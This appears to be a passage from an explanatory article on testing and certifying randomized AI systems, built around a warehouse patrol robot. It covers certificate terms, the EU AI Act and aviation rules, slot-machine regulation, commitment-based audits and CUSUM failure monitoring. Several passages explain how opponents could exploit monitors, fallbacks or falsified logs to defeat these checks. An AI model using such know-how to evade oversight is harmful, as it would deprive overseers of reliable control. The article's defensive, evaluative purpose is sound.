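Pita and colleagues also published how often the police used each of five checkpoints during the same shift in two different weeks. The percentages correspond to 7, 1, 7, 0 and 6 uses in the first week and 4, 5, 5, 3 and 4 in the second. They note that the pattern varied from week to week. A chi-square comparison of the two weeks gives 7.2. If the choices were independent, two samples from an unchanged distribution would differ at least that much about 12% of the time, so chance alone could explain the variation.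 Two weeks of data are also too little to show whether the police followed the intended weights.

Security experts praised the system, but nobody could measure how many attacks it had deterred. Taylor and colleagues suggest using a red team of security professionals who try to defeat the defenses. However, they note that organizations generally avoid fully live exercises because they endanger security staff.

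The random draws must also stay secret. Milind Tambe, who led the research, told ScienceBlog that someone who stole the software and all its inputs would still have to guess the outcome, as if "rolling 50 different dice". That is true only if the thief has neither the seed nor the finished schedule. Jain and colleagues say that ARMOR ran on computers with no network connection, which makes both harder to steal. But none of the ten evaluation methods that Taylor and colleagues list checks how the program generates its random numbers.

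## Issuing a certificate and keeping it valid

A certificate is useful only if it states which requirement, configuration and conditions each claim covers, because the evidence supports nothing broader. Without those details, a buyer may read "certified" on a patrol robot as a promise that the robot is safe.

### A model certificate

Suppose a tester has finished examining the warehouse robot, which now has eight routes. The certificate could contain the following terms:

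- Configuration: patrol software 4.2, map 17, eight routes with a probability of 0.125 each, the current detour rules, a full battery at the start, and a fresh seed from a hardware noise source every evening.
- Scenarios: dry floors, with each night's pallet layout drawn independently from the owner's log of the past year.
- Opponent: burglars who know the software, the routes, their probabilities and every past patrol, but not the seed or tonight's route.
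- Exclusions: wet floors, damage to the robot, errors in the simulator, burglars who move pallets to make the robot miss a checkpoint, and how often patrols catch anyone.
- End of validity: 12 months, or earlier if the robot enters the forklift bay once, the monitoring system raises an alarm, staff start storing pallets differently, or anyone changes the configuration without a review.

The certificate would then list each requirement with its evidence:

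| Requirement | Evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter the forklift bay | A model checker followed every route and detour, with pallets in any position | Probability of zero, if the model is right |
| Miss a checkpoint on at most 3% of nights | 7 failures in 521 simulated nights, where the plan allowed 9 | Failure rate of at most 2.5%, with 95% confidence |
| No route more likely than 0.2 | Review of the code and seed handling, and 1,000 draws on the robot itself, with a restart before each, in which the most common route came up 141 times | No probability above 0.16, with 95% confidence |

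The first statement has no confidence level because it comes from a calculation. The other two each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so a reader who needs both to be true can count on only 90% confidence.

The robot has eight routes partly so that a tester can confirm that it meets the cap of 0.2. Five equally likely routes would meet the cap exactly, but the most common of the five would always make up at least a fifth of the draws, so its upper confidence limit would stay above 0.2 no matter how many draws the tester made.

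### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets testing requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, tests must ensure that these systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose" and use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

"Consistently" most naturally means that a patrol robot's probabilities must stay within their limits. A stricter reading, which would rule out a robot that takes a different route every night, is unlikely because the text mentions probabilistic thresholds and a patrol robot's purpose includes being hard to predict. No court has had to decide this, because Article 9 doesn't apply yet.

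The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

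The Omnibus also took machinery, including the patrol robot, out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover the robot only if its AI counts as high-risk, which depends on whether a fault could endanger people or property and whether the machine needs an assessment by an outside body. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the regulation has no harmonised AI standards yet, although its essential safety requirements still apply.

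The AI Act sets no maximum failure rate. It separately requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", but *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) finds no standard, guideline or court decision that explains what is appropriate. Developers must list and justify their metrics, and most may assess their own compliance. A European standard on accuracy is in preparation, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover procedures and leave the acceptable error rate to developers.

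A skin cancer app with "99.8% accuracy" shows how much depends on the metric. Melanoma is so rare that an app that never detected it could score about as well. Similarly, a patrol robot that has 20 checkpoints to visit each night and reaches 99.8% of them overall could still miss at least one on about 4% of nights, which breaks the owner's limit.

### Aviation's targets and the rules for learned software

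Aviation has numerical limits on failure rates, but regulators don't apply them directly to software. As Levy and Perl describe, engineers rate how serious the failure of each aircraft function would be. The most critical functions, such as flight control, may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. The DO-178 standard for the software within those functions requires a development process in which engineers can trace every requirement through to the code and its tests, but it doesn't require them to measure a failure rate.

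Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that such standards assume engineers can verify behavior "through deterministic testing". They defend machine learning by arguing that a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs, so its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. This defense works for a fixed neural network, but not for a policy that draws its actions at random.

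Two sets of rules for machine learning in aviation are in preparation, and both mostly avoid the issue by limiting their scope. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal that would turn the AI Act's high-risk requirements into detailed specifications for aviation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, it covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train randomized policies, and generative AI will be covered later.

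The second is a joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, two organizations that write technical standards. According to their slides on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before use. It also excludes the two most critical of aviation's five software levels. Reinforcement learning is again left for a later issue.

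Neither scope includes a rule for behavior that varies between identical runs. The slides treat a deployed model as ordinary software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect, and a robot that is allowed to miss a checkpoint on 3% of nights fits neither description. But the slides also equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error, a standard that a randomized policy can meet.

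The joint standard was due in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), issued that month, still lists it as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the target date for a report on what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning. The guidance that EASA (2026) proposed in June does cover reinforcement learning, as well as operations with no human present, and the consultation on it closed in August.

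For now, a developer would probably have to agree on a method with the regulator case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace did this in the United States for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins deliberately chose a function with little effect on safety, and the pilot makes the final decision.

### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

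Levy and Perl want regulators to set numerical limits for AI as they do for aircraft functions. In the first stage of their proposal, an authority publicly sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions in which it applies, ε. Levy and Perl compare setting δ to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate and can't be derived from engineering alone. In the second stage, a tester samples the system's behavior under those conditions and calculates an upper bound on its failure probability. The system passes if that bound is at most δ.

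This division prevents a developer from choosing a convenient limit after seeing the results. The tester also doesn't need access to the system's internals, so an outside body can repeat the test after every update.

One example is a car's emergency braking system, which must work despite glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. The authority gives each condition a share of the total risk, and the average failure probability, weighted by how often each condition occurs, must be at most δ.

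Levy and Perl describe this certification process but didn't carry it out on a real braking system. Their statistical method, RoMA, also relies on a fitted bell curve that can badly underestimate rare failures. However, an authority could keep the two-stage structure and replace RoMA with an ordinary acceptance test, such as the 521-night plan.

They say that repeating the test "either confirms or defeats the original certificate", but a failed repeat doesn't show that the certificate was wrong, because the 521-night test often rejects robots that meet the 3% limit. To show with 95% confidence that the robot breaks the limit, the tester would need at least 23 failures in 521 nights. A result of 10 to 22 failures is inconclusive, and the rules should specify what follows, such as a longer test.

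#### When an opponent chooses the conditions

Levy and Perl deliberately exclude malicious attacks and model failures as random events, as aviation engineers do. Their certificate could be badly misleading for a security robot. Consider a robot with the following failure rates:

| Condition | Share of nights | Chance of missing a checkpoint | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocked aisle | 90% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
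| One blocked aisle | 9% | 10% | 0.90% |
| Two blocked aisles | 1% | 60% | 0.60% |

The robot's average failure rate is 1.95%, so it meets the 3% limit. If burglars block two aisles, the rate rises to 60%, but the certificate is still accurate because it covers only pallets left in the way by accident.

The authority can fix this by setting a worst-case requirement that covers every condition an opponent can create. If burglars can create 40 pallet layouts, the tester applies the 521-night plan to each, or 20,840 simulated nights in total. Requiring the robot to pass every test raises the risk of false rejection but not of false acceptance. A robot that misses checkpoints on 1% of nights in every layout passes all 40 tests only about one time in five, so the tester would need longer tests to avoid rejecting it so often.

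A list of conditions is not enough when the opponent can also choose the details within each condition. Suppose one in a million small alterations to a warning sign makes the robot's camera misread it. Random sampling would correctly estimate a failure probability of one in a million, but an opponent who finds that alteration can use it every night.

Levy and Perl also suggest a monitor that switches the system to a safe fallback when conditions leave the certified range. The patrol robot, for example, might return to its charging station when too many aisles are blocked. Burglars could then end a patrol by moving a few pallets, so the tester has to include the fallback when working out the burglars' best response.

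### Slot machines as a precedent

Gambling regulators have certified randomized machines for decades. They approve the random number generator separately from the payouts, much as a tester can check the patrol robot's random draws separately from its routes.

Nevada's Regulation 14, for example, requires a slot machine's random selection process to pass a chi-square test at 95% confidence and to show no detectable patterns. The machine must also pay back, in theory, at least 75% of the money that players bet. A laboratory can calculate this exactly. Three reels with ten symbols each have 1,000 equally likely combinations. If one combination pays 500 coins and 20 others pay 20 coins each, the average payout for a one-coin bet is

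(1 × 500 + 20 × 20) / 1,000 = 0.90,

or 90%. Inspectors can later compare the program in a casino's machine with the approved version.

Regulators can accept a machine whose next result nobody can predict, as they do with gambling machines. They certify the probabilities of its results, so a player who loses 20 times in a row hasn't shown that the machine is faulty.

The comparison works less well for the robot's behavior after the draw. A slot machine's possible results are all listed in a table, and nothing in the casino changes their probabilities. The robot's failure rate depends on pallets, floors and people, so the tester has to estimate it, and the estimate can become outdated. A wrong payout rate can also be detected quickly because a slot machine may play thousands of games a day, while the robot makes one patrol a night.

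Both kinds of machine depend on keeping the generator's internal state secret. In the 1990s Ron Harris, a programmer at Nevada's gambling regulator, used what he knew about an electronic keno game to predict its numbers. An accomplice won $100,000 in Atlantic City in 1995 before investigators uncovered the scheme. Testers of a patrol robot would also know a lot about its generator, so once testing ends, the robot should get a seed they have never seen.

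### Auditing one disputed decision

Suppose burglars break in through the loading door on a night when the robot took route 2, which reaches that door last. The owner suspects that someone at the security company chose the route to help the burglars. Route 2 should come up on one night in eight, so its use that night doesn't show whether someone chose it or it came up by chance.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, describe a way to settle such disputes with a cryptographic commitment. Their examples include the lottery for US diversity visas, in which a losing applicant can't tell whether the draw was fair. For the robot, the procedure could work as follows:

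1. Each afternoon, the security company's computer generates a new secret seed. It applies a hash function, which turns the seed into a short fingerprint, and sends the fingerprint to the auditor.
2. The auditor replies with a random number.
3. The robot combines the seed with the auditor's number to get a value u between 0 and 1, and takes route number ⌊8u⌋ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.
4. After a dispute, the company gives the auditor that night's seed. The auditor checks that it matches the fingerprint and repeats the calculation.

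The robot took route 2. If the calculation also gives route 2, the robot followed the draw. If u is 0.58, then 8u is 4.64 and the robot should have taken route 5, so somebody overrode the draw or changed the software.

The fingerprint doesn't reveal the seed, and the company can't later find a different seed with the same fingerprint. For this to hold, the seed must be too long for anyone to find by trying every possibility.

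Without the auditor's number, a dishonest company could try seeds until one produced the route it wanted, which would take eight attempts on average. The company gets the auditor's number only after committing to a seed, so neither side can control the result alone. The auditor's number doesn't help burglars unless they also have the seed.

The company must also commit to the software, the list of routes and any other inputs to the draw. Otherwise it could keep the committed seed but change the result by swapping two routes on the list. Each night needs its own independent seed, so that revealing an old one doesn't expose future patrols. The contract should treat a missing seed as a violation, or the company could claim to have lost any seed that would reveal cheating.

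A successful audit shows only that the robot followed the agreed rule that night, and the rule may still be bad. The method is also harder to apply to language-model agents, because rounding differences can prevent an exact replay.

### Detecting a rising failure rate

The robot may fail more often as its wheels wear out or the warehouse fills up. EASA (2026) suggests that aviation authorities ask how developers will detect declining performance, misuse and unexpected behavior after deployment. Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems will need a plan for this monitoring. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

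A single entry into the forklift bay should stop the robot at once. The requirement permits some missed checkpoints, so those need a statistical alarm. A common choice is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adapts the scoring in Wald's sequential test. To watch for a rise from 1% to 3% in the share of nights with a missed checkpoint, the tester adds 54 points for each such night and subtracts one point for each night without a miss. The score never falls below zero, so a good year doesn't offset a later decline. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold.

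A lower threshold detects problems sooner but causes more false alarms. If nights are independent and the score starts at zero, the average number of nights before an alarm is:

| True failure rate | Threshold of 100 points | Threshold of 150 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (false alarm) | 780 nights | 2,800 nights |
| 3% | 113 nights | 189 nights |
| 10% | 24 nights | 36 nights |

With a threshold of 150, the owner would get a false alarm about once every eight years, but would take about six months to notice that the failure rate had tripled. By then the robot would have missed checkpoints on five or six nights. No threshold avoids this trade-off, because a single robot produces only one result a night.

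Combining results from several robots speeds up detection if they all have the same problem. With 20 robots and the 150-point threshold, the average delay in detecting a rise to 3% falls to about ten nights. False alarms would then come about every 140 nights, so the manufacturer might choose a higher threshold. A fault in one robot would be harder to detect in the combined score, so each robot also needs its own score.

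The alarm depends on the log, so if the robot records a checkpoint as visited when it was only nearby, its failure rate can rise without affecting the score. The owner also needs to check separately that the robot's actual routes are still unpredictable.

### Which changes require a new test

Repeating every test after every update would discourage repairs, while repeating none would leave the certificate describing a robot that no longer exists. The tester can instead work out which evidence each change affects. For the model certificate, the answers might be:

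| Change | Check the forklift bay again? | Repeat the 3% test? | Check the route cap again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different probabilities for the same routes | No | Yes, unless each route has passed separately | Yes |
| A new route | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new detour rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| A new random number generator | No | No, if the route probabilities stay the same | Yes |
| More stray pallets than in the owner's log | No | Yes | No |
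| New wheels that brake differently | Yes | Yes | No |

Adding pallets doesn't affect the evidence about the forklift bay because the model checker allowed pallets in any position. Worst-case evidence takes more work at first but stays valid through more changes.

Aviation regulators take a similar approach. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that under EASA's guidance, an earlier approval doesn't automatically carry over when the hardware or software that runs a trained model changes. The change requires an analysis of which assurance objectives the developer has to reassess.

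Design changes also have legal consequences under the AI Act. Under the Omnibus, most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt until their design changes significantly. New units of the same model are also exempt. A manufacturer could therefore keep selling an old design without meeting the new requirements, but would have to meet them all after a significant redesign, even one that made the system safer.
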